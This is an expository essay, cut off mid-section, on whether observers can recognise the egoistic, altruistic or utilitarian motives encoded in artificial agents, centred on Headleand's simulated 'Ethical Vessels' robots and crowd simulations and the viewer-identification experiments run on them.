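# Agents Built with Moral Motives, and Whether Observers Recognise Them

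## Encoded motives and perceived motives

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that deals with machines whose behaviour takes account of right and wrong. Mitchell Waldrop coined the term in a magazine article in 1987, and researchers held the first symposium on building such machines in 2005. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes four categories proposed by the philosopher James Moor. An assembly-line robot has an ethical impact if it replaces a worker, even if nobody programmed ethics into it. An autopilot is implicitly ethical because its engineers built it to get passengers down safely. An explicit ethical agent has moral premises in its program and uses them to select its actions. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them, and so far only human beings qualify.

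Some researchers build explicit agents that act on one particular moral motive, then test whether people can identify it. The encoded motive is the one the designer writes into the agent as an objective, a rule or an instruction. People then watch the agent, play alongside it or read about it, and the motive they attribute to it is the perceived motive. Researchers can compare the two because the designer knows which motive was encoded. Psychologists who study human motives never have a known motive to compare against.

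Observers can have a good impression of an agent without recognising the motive encoded in it. They may like the agent, trust it, or find its movements lifelike (a quality researchers call believability) and still think its generosity is calculated.

### Whose welfare enters the objective

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* defines behaviour as altruistic when it is motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Egoistic behaviour aims only at the agent's own benefit. Utilitarianism requires agents to bring about the greatest overall good, including their own, and to count everyone's happiness equally. According to the encyclopedia's *The History of Utilitarianism*, it differs from egoism in the scope of the consequences that matter.

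Scope is something a programmer can write down. Let the agent choose the action with the highest value of

*a* × (its own welfare) + *b* × (the summed welfare of everyone else).

The two weights then fix the motive. Suppose the agent can help another at a cost *c* to itself, and the other gains *g*.

| Encoded motive | Own weight *a* | Others' weight *b* | The agent helps when |
|---|---|---|---|
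| Egoism | 1 | 0 | helping pays the agent (*c* is negative) |
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 1 | *g* is greater than *c* |
| Altruism | 0 | 1 | *g* is greater than zero |

The utilitarian agent and the altruistic agent both help when the recipient gains more than the helper loses. They differ only when the helper would lose more than the recipient gains. For example, only the altruistic agent would give up five units of health so that somebody else gains two.

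This altruism is stricter than the kind philosophers describe. A driver who slows down near playing children, partly for their sake and partly for fear of prosecution, still acts altruistically on the encyclopedia's account, because one act can have several motives. So does a man who gives a stranger a theatre ticket he is too ill to use, although he loses nothing. An agent that gives its own welfare zero weight has no mixed motives and no limit on what it will give up. Few people have met anyone like that, which may affect how they describe such an agent's motives.

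Philosophers also distinguish altruism from acting on principle. Someone who returns a borrowed book because they promised to has a moral motive but not an altruistic one. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist whose experiments take up much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, calls the ultimate goal of upholding a moral principle, such as the utilitarian principle, "principlism". On that view, a utilitarian who pulls a stranger out of a river to uphold that principle has not acted from altruism, even if the stranger could never tell the difference.

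A definition also leaves decisions to the programmer, such as whether welfare means health, points or survival. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that well-being in simple dilemmas is often measured by who lives and who dies, that different measures can give different answers, and that adding up utilities across people may be inappropriate. So two programmers could both encode "utilitarianism" and produce agents that behave differently. If observers fail to recognise the motive, the cause may be how it was encoded.

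### One rescue and several motives

The word "altruism" has a behavioural sense and a psychological one. In the behavioural sense, an act is altruistic if it benefits others, disadvantages the agent in some way, and brings no compensating benefit that the agent can foresee, regardless of the agent's motive. The psychological sense, which most philosophers use, concerns ultimate desires, which an agent has for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010) argue in *Altruism as a Thick Concept* that a psychological definition fits everyday speech better than a behavioural one, but that both miss a normative element in the word. If they are right, untrained observers who call an agent altruistic are making a claim about its motive and perhaps praising it too.

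The distinction between ultimate and instrumental desires has a rough counterpart in artificial agents. An agent with a purely egoistic objective may still learn to help others if helping brings it reward. Their welfare is then a means to that reward, whereas an agent with an altruistic objective is built to maximise their welfare itself. The helpful act can look the same in both cases.

May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. May remarks that it would be odd to suggest Pam is ultimately after her own benefit when she is risking her life, but the psychological egoist holds that she is. At least four motives fit what she did: she may care about Jim and give no thought to herself, she may have judged that his life outweighed the risk to hers, she may expect him to repay her, or she may want to look good to onlookers. Evolutionary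 theorists treat the last two, reciprocity and reputation, as rival explanations of helping in general. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism*, describe reproductive altruism as an extreme form that neither future reciprocity nor individual reputation can explain.

An observer can tell the motives apart only by seeing a changed scene in which they lead to different acts. The table assumes that Pam has only one motive at a time and, except in the last row, that Jim stands to gain more than she stands to lose.

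| Change to the scene | Altruism | Utilitarianism | Expected repayment | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, Jim included, will learn who saved him | rescue | rescue | no rescue | no rescue |
| A crowd watches, but Jim can never repay her | rescue | rescue | no rescue | rescue |
| Jim can repay her, but only in secret | rescue | rescue | rescue | no rescue |
| Jim risks a small burn and Pam risks death | rescue | no rescue | no rescue | no rescue |

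Batson and other psychologists created altered scenes of this sort in the laboratory. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then received an unexpected invitation to spend time with her. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt while reading and others to stay objective. They also led some to believe that nobody would know if they declined, and others to believe that both Janet and the experimenter would know. If students helped because they feared disapproval, they should have offered less help when nobody would know. But those who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more help than those asked to stay objective, whether or not anyone would know.

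A 1981 experiment tested a different selfish motive, the wish to end an unpleasant experience. Students watched Elaine, an actor, appear to receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Depending on their group, those who refused could leave at once or had to watch eight more trials. If people help only to relieve their own distress, leaving at once should work as well as helping. Students who believed that Elaine shared their values and interests, which tends to raise empathy, were willing to help even when they could leave.

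Critics offered egoistic explanations for these results. A student who feels for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving, so leaving would not provide an escape, though a later experiment by Stocks and colleagues gave evidence against this. A religious student may believe that God sees what people do in secret, a possibility nobody has systematically explored. Batson knew of no clear evidence on whether moral principles work as ultimate goals. The experiments make several egoistic explanations much less plausible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as inconclusive. When the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, even students who felt considerable empathy showed the egoistic pattern. One would expect this if they really wanted to help but wanted more strongly to avoid pain, so judging someone's motives by a single refusal can be misleading.

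The designer of an artificial agent can identify its motive by reading the code. Observers have to infer it from behaviour, as psychologists do, but with far less evidence, often one short clip. The results of a recognition test therefore depend on the scenes as much as on the observers. If no scene shows an agent giving up more than others gain, observers can only guess which agent is altruistic and which is utilitarian. In Bayesian models of observers, behaviour that is equally probable under two motives leaves the odds between them unchanged.

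### Ways of asking

The most direct method is an identification test, in which observers pick or rank motives from a list and the researcher scores their answers against the encoded motive. This produces a number, but the list influences the answers. Observers may choose "utilitarian" from the list when they would never have thought of it themselves, and they can't choose "wants to look good" unless it is listed. Free description avoids this problem by having observers say in their own words what the agent was doing and why, which also shows whether they think of motives at all. Someone must then sort the answers into categories, which is difficult when an answer like "it was being nice" fits altruism and utilitarianism equally well.

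Ratings of traits, such as kindness on a scale from one to seven, measure differences of degree. If observers rate the altruistic agent kinder than the egoistic one, they have noticed a difference without necessarily identifying either motive, and a friendly face could have produced the same gap. Wiese, Metta and Wykowska (2017), in *Robots As Intentional Agents*, describe rating scales and interviews as cheap and easy to use, but open to social acceptability bias and unable to capture processes people are not aware of. They also point out that people attribute minds to things they do not believe have one, and do so more readily when they lack social connection or know little about how the system works. A vivid account of a robot's intentions may therefore reflect the observer more than the robot. Researchers can guard against this by showing comparable observers agents that differ only in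 the encoded motive and checking whether the answers change.

Some researchers study people's choices instead of asking them what they think. When players choose a partner for the next round, they reveal a preference with something at stake. But even a selfish player has reason to want a generous partner, whether that partner is altruistic or aims to maximise everyone's total welfare, so the choice may not show which motive the player perceived. Blame is also an indirect measure of perceived motives, because it shows how people judge a choice. An observer can understand that a machine sacrificed one person to save five and condemn it for that reason.

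In tests modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game, including the Moral Turing Test for language models, people guess whether a human or a machine produced some behaviour. Success shows that the machine's behaviour passes for human. But humans act from all of the motives above, so success does not show which motive the observer perceived.

Any score needs to be compared with what guessing would produce. If people choose from three motives and only one is right, 30 people guessing blindly will give about 10 correct answers. They will give 15 or more about 4 times in 100, so a small group with half its answers right is only modest evidence that people recognise the motives. Headleand (2016), in *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, reports that viewers of simulated characters did better than chance. That rules out blind guessing but doesn't show which motives people recognised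 and which they mixed up.

A confusion table shows how often observers gave each answer (columns) for each encoded motive (rows), with correct answers on the diagonal. The figures below are invented, with 30 answers for each agent.

| Encoded motive | "Altruistic" | "Utilitarian" | "Egoistic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| Utilitarianism | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Egoism | 2 | 2 | 26 |

The observers gave 54 correct answers out of 90, or 60%, far above the 33% expected from guessing. Yet they could hardly tell the altruistic agent from the utilitarian one. Observers who always identified the egoistic agent and guessed between the other two would average 67%, so a high overall score doesn't show that observers can make the distinction that most interests moral philosophers. How often observers gave each answer also matters, because an observer who answers "egoistic" every time gets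 the egoistic agent right without recognising its motive.

### How researchers have evaluated ethical machines

Experiments of this kind are unusual in machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. More than half contained no evaluation or only an informal one, meaning a few example scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. About half of the rest gave formal proofs that a system meets its specification, and the others reported tests comparing its output with the judgement of ordinary people or experts, or with the law. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks and no consensus on the correct output.

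Even when ordinary people took part, their moral judgments were used to test whether the machine chose what people think is right. None of the survey's categories covers whether an observer can tell what the machine is trying to achieve. However, the survey left out simulations of how ethics emerges and allowed only one paper per author for similar systems, so it is not a complete record of recognition experiments.

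*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) is a newer survey of work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It narrowed 605 search results to a few dozen papers (it gives the number as 62 in one place and 48 in another). Researchers mostly put the ethics into the reward, and most did not say which moral theory they had in mind. They seldom used the same test environments, and they generally compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics, not with one built on a rival theory. Such a comparison can show that the added component changed the behaviour, but showing that the behaviour is recognisably utilitarian as opposed to altruistic requires comparing agents of both kinds.

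Researchers have also applied this design to language models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) compares agents with a moral component to versions without one on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games that scores harmful conduct. Ethical instructions made the language-model agent slightly worse on deception and better in every other category. The paper acknowledges that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical option open to an agent. A count of bad acts therefore does not reveal the motive either, which is the problem of Pam's rescue in reverse.

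More recent proposals cover more than earlier ones, but not whether people can recognise an agent's motive. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) lists ten criteria for judging language models as moral agents, including trustworthiness, partial transparency and moral imagination. The validation procedure in *EEFA* (2026), a framework for the ethical evaluation of AI agents, has not yet been applied. According to *ABHBench* (2026), prevailing evaluations typically test whether a model's choices in written scenarios agree with human moral standards. A model could pass such a test with any of several motives.

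## Simple robots wired with four moral theories

Headleand was looking for the simplest mechanism that could exhibit ethical behaviour. His first moral agents, which he called Ethical Vessels, were small solar-powered robots simple enough that a reader can trace their motives through the wiring. He described them as if someone might build them, but ran them only in simulation. He made an egoist first, then a hedonist, a utilitarian and an altruist. Headleand and his two supervisors published part of the work as *Towards ethical robots* (2016), whose abstract mentions only egoism and altruism.

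### Braitenberg's vehicles

The vessels are based on "vehicles" that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in 1984. A typical vehicle has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel, with only wires between them. If each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. Braitenberg called this behaviour fear. If the wires cross over, the vehicle swings towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, which he called aggression. If each sensor instead slows the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest near it, which he called love.

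None of these machines stores a goal or compares one action with another. The introduction to a software simulator, *Braitenberg Vehicles*, explains Braitenberg's law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention", which holds that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. Observers who try to identify an encoded motive have the harder task.

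### Two lights and a measure of welfare

Headleand's Two Lights experiment is named after a light in the environment and a light on each vessel. The light in the environment is a resource that charges a nearby vessel's battery, faster the closer the vessel gets. A vessel away from the resource slowly loses charge, and Headleand calls a vessel with an empty battery dead. The light on top of each vessel shows its welfare to its neighbours, on a scale from red (−1) to blue (+1). Being near a resource and having a battery more than half full count as pleasure, while collisions and a battery less than half full count as pain.

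The thesis prints this formula for welfare:

*V* = 0.5 × (*d* − *r*) / (*R* − *r*) + (*p* − 0.5) − *b*

Here *d* is the vessel's distance from the resource, *r* is the distance within which the light is at full strength, and *R* is the greatest distance at which the vessel can charge. The battery level *p* runs from 0 to 1, and *b* is 0.5 if another vessel has hit this one and 0 otherwise.

The first term is 0 at distance *r* and 0.5 at distance *R*, so welfare would rise as the vessel moved away from the light, contrary to the text's description of vessels getting more pleasure the closer they are. Replacing *d* − *r* with *R* − *d* corrects the error. The mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the program, because one of Headleand's images shows the vessels nearest the light with a welfare of 1, while the printed formula would give them 0.5 at most.

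As an example of the corrected formula, let *r* be 1 and *R* be 3. Vessels A and B are both at distance 1. A's battery is 80% full, so its welfare is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and B's is 70% full, so its welfare is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Vessel C is stuck behind them at distance 3 with its battery 10% full, so its welfare is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and a collision would lower that to −0.9. The printed formula would give C a welfare of 0.1, so a vessel close to death would show a faintly blue light.

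### Four designs, each built on the last

Headleand gave the egoist the same wiring as Braitenberg's loving vehicle. The egoist drives to the nearest resource and stops. It cannot detect other vessels, so it may block one behind it until that vessel's battery runs out. Braitenberg called this circuit love when the vehicle approached a lamp, and Headleand called it egoism when the vehicle approached a source of energy.

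The hedonist also has bump sensors on all four sides. It moves forward when another vessel hits it from behind, turns away when hit from the side, and reverses when hit from the front. This wiring responds only to the hedonist's own pain, but the resulting movements make room for others. Headleand thought the vessel looked courteous, so the perceived motive already differs from the encoded one. But hedonists will only shuffle around a resource and will not leave the charging zone.

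When hedonists crowded around a single light, they formed two groups. The earliest arrivals sat still with full welfare, while latecomers circled them with a welfare of 0.3 to 0.8 and tried to push in. Headleand describes the outer vessels as "panicked and swerving around" in BBC News' *Meet the 'ethical' robots that behave like penguins*. If an outer vessel found a gap, it became calm, and the vessel it displaced began to circle. All the vessels had identical wiring, so an observer would have been wrong to think that the calm and panicked ones had different characters.

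For the utilitarian, Headleand added an "empathy sensor" that picks up the welfare lights of all vessels within five units, its own included. Red light sends more power to the motors and blue light slows them. In the simulation the sensor reading is a weighted average:

empathy = Σ *wᵢhᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 − *dᵢ*/5

Each *hᵢ* is a vessel's welfare and each *dᵢ* is its distance from the sensor. The vessel is at distance zero from itself, so its own welfare gets the full weight of 1 and everyone else's gets less. Headleand acknowledges that the vessel always shows some preference for its own needs. It also reacts only to how its neighbours are doing now, whereas a philosophical utilitarian would compare what would happen under each possible action.

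The altruist has the same sensor, with a shield that hides its own light. Headleand noticed that such a vessel might still ignore one suffering neighbour among several contented ones, so he proposed separate controls for red and blue light. He called a vessel that ignores blue light charitable and one that ignores red light elitist. The altruists in his simulation were charitable, leaving themselves out of the average and counting a neighbour only if its welfare was zero or below.

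In the example above, if B is one unit from A and C is two units away, their weights are 0.8 and 0.6.

| Vessels that A's sensor counts | Calculation | Average | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (utilitarian) | (0.8 + 0.56 − 0.24) / 2.4 | 0.47 | stays |
| B and C (shield only) | (0.56 − 0.24) / 1.4 | 0.23 | stays |
| C only (altruist as simulated) | −0.24 / 0.6 | −0.40 | moves away |

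Headleand says the altruists behave very differently because they ignore themselves. But he changed two things at once, and in this example the shield alone would not make A move. A moves because it also ignores B, which is content. He reports no results for a vessel with only the shield, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

The altruist also keeps the egoist's wiring, so when no vessel in need is nearby, it drives to a light and charges. Its own welfare therefore sometimes has weight, whereas it would always have zero weight under a strict altruistic objective.

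### Survival in the simulations

Each simulation had 15 vessels of one type in a square world, 26 units to a side. A vessel that left by one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Headleand ran every type 200 times with one, two and three lights, for 10,000 time steps per run. The table shows the average number of survivors.

| Vessel | One light | Two lights | Three lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
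| Hedonist | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Utilitarian | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Altruist | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

Tripling the number of lights saved fewer than two more egoists, which suggests that a shortage of lights was not their main problem. Egoists that met head-on could not back away and stayed jammed until their batteries ran out. Others died because they were blocked by vessels that had already parked. Bump sensors prevented much of this among the hedonists.

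The utilitarians spread out among the lights when there were several and took turns when there was only one. As the batteries of the vessels on the outside ran down, their own lights turned red. Once the red outweighed the contentment of the vessels inside, those vessels drove outwards and let the others in. One vessel in distress was not enough to make another leave, so in the example A would stay even if C's welfare fell to −1. The vessels that had just left were well charged, so their blue light would have helped to keep the newcomers in place while the newcomers charged. Headleand compares this to emperor penguins, which rotate through a huddle so that each stays warm.

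Altruists had no such protection. Because they ignored blue light, a single hungry vessel could drive off one that had barely begun to charge. The displaced vessel then had to travel with little power, and its replacement would leave just as readily when the next one arrived. Headleand traced the altruists' paths and found that those that died had either just left a light or were returning to one.

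Headleand notes that the result fits an old complaint by defenders of egoism, that altruism is destructive because altruists treat their own lives as something to sacrifice. The runs are weak evidence for that, because every vessel was an altruist, so the places they gave up went to others that soon gave them up too. A small design change in the next chapter also removed the problem. Headleand added a switch that turns off the empathy sensor when the vessel's own welfare falls below zero, so that an altruist in trouble becomes an egoist. With one light, an average of 14.1 of the 15 vessels survived, more than in any of the four original designs.

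He also moved the switching point. With one light, 13.2 vessels survived when it was −0.3 and 12.6 when it was 0.3. He calls the −0.3 version egoist-biased, but by his own description of the switch, that vessel stays altruistic for longer, so the names appear to be reversed. In an identification test, such a mistake would lead researchers to score observers against the wrong motive.

Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, found a similar pattern with agents that do calculate consequences. They put utilitarian, altruistic and egoistic agents into Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents gather resources. Utilitarian societies were more than twice as likely to survive as the others and gathered three times as much. Societies of agents that were more than 80% selfish often died out, and completely selfless ones were also prone to fail. The two projects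 used very different agents, so the advantage of balancing one's own welfare against that of others probably doesn't depend on Headleand's wiring.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed egoists with utilitarians in the same world, and good outcomes began to appear once at least 40% of the agents were utilitarian. Headleand kept his four types apart, so nobody could watch an altruist give up its place to an egoist that then refused to move, which would have made the difference between the two types much easier to see.

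### Who judged the behaviour

Headleand assessed the vessels for "face validity" by judging whether their behaviour fitted the description of each theory, and concluded that it did. But he had designed the vessels, knew which type he was watching, and had given each type its own colour on the screen. He did not ask other people to name the motives until later, when he used more human-like characters. His judgement shows that someone who already knows the answer can read the behaviour that way. He was aware of the temptation to do so, and told BBC News that "you start to anthropomorphise them".

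Headleand says that survival is not an ideal criterion for ethical behaviour and that he used it because he could count it. Survival is even weaker evidence of whether observers would recognise the vessels' moral motives. Someone who knew only that 4.9 vessels of one type and 7.2 of another survived could not tell whether the first type was more generous or just worse at steering.

The vessels' movements are more informative. An egoist may die behind a crowd that blocked its way, and an altruist may die after moving away from the light. Hedonists and utilitarians would be harder to tell apart, since both shift to let others in. They differ most clearly in that utilitarians leave the charging zone altogether, so a viewer would have to watch a crowded light long enough to see them change places. Even then, the viewer might call the utilitarians altruistic, because they give up a good position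 to a vessel in need.

### Can a machine without reasons act ethically?

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two early researchers in machine ethics, set a standard that the vessels cannot meet. Headleand reports their view that a machine that makes ethical judgements but cannot justify them lacks something essential to an ethical agent, and that it could justify them only if it explicitly represented ethical principles. The only explanation for why an altruist vessel left the light is that red light increased the power to its motors. The utilitarian vessel does store a number for the welfare around it, but nothing in its circuits represents the idea that welfare is worth promoting.

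The objection matters in practice because if an autonomous car kills a pedestrian, somebody will have to explain what it did. Headleand accepts that machines built from simple reactions can be less clear and less predictable than those that follow stated principles, and he limits his approach to creative uses such as films and games.

Headleand's main reply is that he claims less than the objection assumes. He deliberately avoided calling the vessels ethical and described their behaviour as "ethic-like". He told BBC News, "We are not saying these robots are ethical", and added that if something looks and quacks like a duck, he will accept it as a duck for the purposes of a simulation. This answers the Andersons' objection, because a character in a film need only look generous. In his conclusion, however, he says that his agents, including the vessels, do qualify as "artificial ethical agents",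 which he defines as autonomous entities capable of acting according to morally defined considerations. This definition lets the designer supply those considerations and does not require the agent to give reasons, so the disagreement is partly about what "ethical" should mean.

Headleand also argues that explicit reasoning faces the frame problem, because a machine that judges actions by their consequences must decide which consequences to consider and when to stop. He describes a robot by Alan Winfield and colleagues that simulates the results of its possible actions before choosing one. When two stand-ins for humans were in equal danger, the robot rescued one in only 58% of runs, because it generally could not decide between them. A vessel avoids the frame problem by reacting to the present moment, but this means ignoring consequences, which are central to utilitarianism. The altruist leaves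 the light without estimating whether the other vessel will reach it, and may die without having helped anyone.

Headleand also cites researchers who think that humans usually make a moral judgement first and justify it with reasoning afterwards. If they are right, a lack of prior reasoning would separate the vessels from us less sharply than the Andersons suggest. There would still be a difference, because people can examine the reasons they give, find them poor and act differently next time.

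*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) presents the separate views of other researchers, who remain divided. Alejandro Rosas says that when robots have built-in rules, only the programmers use the ethical principles, which describes the vessels well. Ben Byford thinks the argument makes little difference if we care only about how a machine behaves. Byford's point is more useful for an identification test, because observers can name the encoded motive correctly or incorrectly whether it is written as a principle or wired in.

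Morality built from sensing and acting can also go beyond reflexes. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose robots that learn right and wrong from their own experience. In their example, a robot sees one agent hit another and hears a cry of pain. It should work out who caused the harm, respond with something like anger or compassion, and perhaps step in. To do this, it needs to learn from others' reactions, understand causes and infer other agents' goals. The vessels have a rough equivalent of bodily welfare and can detect it in others, but they learn nothing and cannot tell a neighbour that was pushed away from one that has just arrived.

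Headleand suggests that future agents could have a separate module to explain their actions. This would meet the demand for a justification only if the explanation matched the mechanism that caused the action. An altruist vessel could announce that it left to save a neighbour, and the announcement would sound just as convincing if it had only responded to a red lamp.

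## A simulated crowd whose motives viewers had to name

Headleand had judged the vessels himself, but when he moved on to characters meant to pass for people, he asked other people to judge them. He gave moral motives to a simulated crowd escaping from danger and ran two online experiments, with 51 and 78 participants. Participants watched each type of crowd and ranked its possible motives from most to least likely. For every type, more than half ranked the encoded motive first. When they were wrong, they tended to confuse altruists with utilitarians, and egoists with agents that had no moral motive.

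### A crowd in danger

The videos show a square hall with obstacles and narrow exits, like a shopping mall or a conference centre. A danger, such as an explosion, is at a fixed spot, and agents within 40 metres of it try to get away. Agents occasionally suffer random injuries. An injured agent turns red, slows to a fifth of its normal speed and calls for help, and agents within 20 metres can hear the call. Another agent can cure the injured one by touching it.

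A rescuer loses time and may have to move closer to the danger. But Headleand doesn't describe any way for the danger to hurt anyone, so viewers have to imagine what a rescuer is risking. The hall therefore has no clear case where a helper loses more than the recipient gains, and viewers would need one to tell altruists from utilitarians.

### Drives and moral modules

Eight drives push each agent in different directions, and it moves along their average. Three modules, one for each moral motive, strengthen or weaken the drives. The table gives the values from the thesis's appendix and leaves out the drive to avoid obstacles, which no module changes.

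| Drive | Normal weight | Egoism | Altruism | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for an exit | 1.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Flee the danger | 1.2 | +2.0 | −2.0 | none |
| Help a neighbour in need | 0.5 | none | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Stay close to the group | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | none |
| Move in the same direction as neighbours | 0.4 | none | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Keep away from neighbours | 0.9 | none | +2.0 | +2.0 |
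| Wander | 0.3 | −0.5 | none | none |

An agent's welfare depends on how close it is to an exit and to the middle of the group around it, whereas the vessels' welfare depended on a battery. The egoism module is always active. The altruism module always strengthens the drive to help, but makes its other changes only when the average welfare of the neighbours in view is below zero. The utilitarian module includes the agent's own welfare in that average and changes nothing unless the average is below zero. Even then, it promotes helping only if the agent's own welfare is above zero.

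According to the main text of the thesis, the utilitarian module does not weaken the drive to reach an exit, but the appendix lists the same reduction in that drive for this module as for the altruism module. If Headleand used the appendix values, the two modules were more alike than his description suggests.

He also blended the motives. The module that gave a crowd its name had a weight of 0.7, and each of the other two had 0.15. For an agent in the altruist crowd whose neighbours are doing badly, the total change to the exit drive is therefore

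0.15 × 2.0 − 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.15 × 1.5 = −0.98.

The same calculation gives the totals below for the three drives that reveal most about a motive. "Distressed" means the averages are below zero while the agent's own welfare is above zero.

| Crowd | Neighbours | Head for an exit | Flee the danger | Help a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | content | +1.40 | +1.40 | +0.45 |
| Egoist | distressed | +0.95 | +1.10 | +1.05 |
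| Altruist | content | +0.30 | +0.30 | +2.10 |
| Altruist | distressed | −0.98 | −1.10 | +2.70 |
| Utilitarian | content | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| Utilitarian | distressed | −0.98 | 0 | +3.25 |

According to the thesis, the program multiplies a drive's normal weight by this total. An agent with no active modules would have no drives and stand still, so the real rule was probably different. The totals still show which drives each motive favours. Utilitarians are no more inclined to help than egoists when their neighbours are content, but slightly more inclined than altruists when their neighbours are distressed. A viewer who saw a single rescue could therefore hardly tell whether the crowd was utilitarian or altruist.

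To set these values, Headleand studied news footage of real crowds, including people running from tear gas, a charging bull and a loose leopard. He saw some bystanders ignore a person in distress and others start to help, then turn back. Occasionally someone moved closer to the danger to rescue another person. He then ran 129 simulations, adjusting the values until the crowds behaved as he expected.

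After this tuning, egoists ran straight for the nearest exit and often jammed it. Altruists kept more space between themselves, stepped aside at the exits to let others through, and went back for the injured. Utilitarians left in small groups that sometimes formed queues, and some began a rescue but gave up. Headleand had tuned the crowds to match his own idea of each motive, so the experiments tested whether other people shared that idea.

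### Simulated emotions

Headleand suspected that moral behaviour without emotion would look robotic, so he added simulated emotions that he could switch on or off. He used a model in which three brain chemicals determine eight basic emotions. An agent's serotonin rises as it nears the middle of its group, its dopamine rises as it nears an exit, and its adrenaline rises as it nears the danger. The three levels mark a point in a three-dimensional space, and the agent takes on the emotion closest to that point.

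At each step, the emotion changes the weights of the moral modules. Joy moves 0.03 from egoism to altruism, while distress adds 0.05 to egoism and takes 0.02 from altruism. Headleand gives the example of a parent outside a burning building whose child is trapped inside. Distress makes the parent run away. At a safe distance the parent calms down, compassion grows stronger, and the parent goes back in. Because the weights change slowly, the parent may reach the child before fear takes over again.

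This makes the encoded motive less stable. Going by the printed figures, 11 steps of distress would raise the weight of egoism in an altruist from 0.15 to 0.70 and lower the weight of altruism from 0.70 to 0.48. The agent would then be mostly egoistic, but "altruistic" would still be the right answer in the experiment.

### The identification test

Headleand designed his own test because the existing ones did not suit these characters. The Moral Turing Test requires agents that can talk. In another test, by Alan Winfield and colleagues, a robot passes if it stops a person from walking into a hole. An egoist would fail, although in Headleand's view it would only be following a different ethical theory.

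Viewers first read a short definition of each motive. Egoism meant actions in the agent's own interest, with no obligation to others. Altruism meant actions that benefit others but not the agent, and may harm the agent. Utilitarianism meant actions that benefit the community as a whole rather than a specific individual.

Headleand recorded three videos of each type of crowd, with different starting positions. The website picked one of the three at random for each viewer and shuffled the order of the crowds. Viewers ranked the motives for each video and could add a comment. Afterwards they rated how believable each crowd was, from 1 to 5, and ranked the crowds by believability.

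### Three motives, with and without emotion

The 51 people in the first experiment, most of them in the UK, each watched six videos. Every motive appeared once with the emotion layer and once without it. The table shows which motive they ranked first.

| Encoded motive | Emotion | "Egoistic" | "Altruistic" | "Utilitarian" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | off | 37 | 1 | 13 | 72.5% |
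| Egoism | on | 39 | 3 | 9 | 76.5% |
| Altruism | off | 4 | 34 | 13 | 66.7% |
| Altruism | on | 5 | 29 | 17 | 56.9% |
| Utilitarianism | off | 3 | 20 | 28 | 54.9% |
| Utilitarianism | on | 2 | 16 | 33 | 64.7% |

Overall, viewers' first choices were correct 64.7% of the time without the emotion layer and 66.0% with it, compared with 33% by chance. The difference is two answers out of 153, so the emotion layer did not make the motives easier to recognise. With it, viewers correctly identified altruists five fewer times and utilitarians five more times. Changes that small could be luck, but they fit the design, because distress pushes altruists towards egoism and an agent that wavers between helping and escaping looks more like a utilitarian.

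These viewers could tell altruists from utilitarians to some extent. For the altruist and utilitarian crowds, counting only the answers "altruistic" and "utilitarian", 62 out of 95 were correct both without emotion and with it. That is 65%, where guessing would give 50%. But the viewers also missed about a quarter of the egoists, so their overall scores were close to the 67% expected from viewers who always spot the egoists and guess between the other two motives.

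Only a few viewers left comments, but some explained how they made this distinction. Those who recognised the altruists wrote about helping, while those who recognised the utilitarians wrote about indecision. One of the latter described an agent that had "changed his mind and left him so he could escape". In fact, the code for helping had stopped applying, perhaps because the agent's own welfare had dropped below zero. The viewer had still noticed a real difference between the two modules, because an altruist keeps trying to help however low its own welfare falls.

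Abandoned rescues were an imperfect clue to an agent's motives. While tuning the egoists, Headleand saw one turn towards an injured neighbour, slow down and then carry on to the exit. The small share of altruism in its blend had briefly diverted it.

Another viewer ranked utilitarianism first for the egoist crowd because "the people left injured individuals behind so that everyone else could escape easier". This reading is sensible, because if stopping to help would block an exit, a utilitarian should keep moving, and an egoist would too. The viewer saw the behaviour accurately but inferred a motive other than egoism.

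### A crowd with no moral motive

For the second experiment, Headleand added a control crowd whose agents had only their basic drives, with the moral modules and the emotion layer switched off. The three moral crowds all had the emotion layer on this time. He also gave viewers a fourth label, "unmotivated", which he defined as actions "not motivated by ethical concerns". The 78 viewers each watched four videos and gave these first choices.

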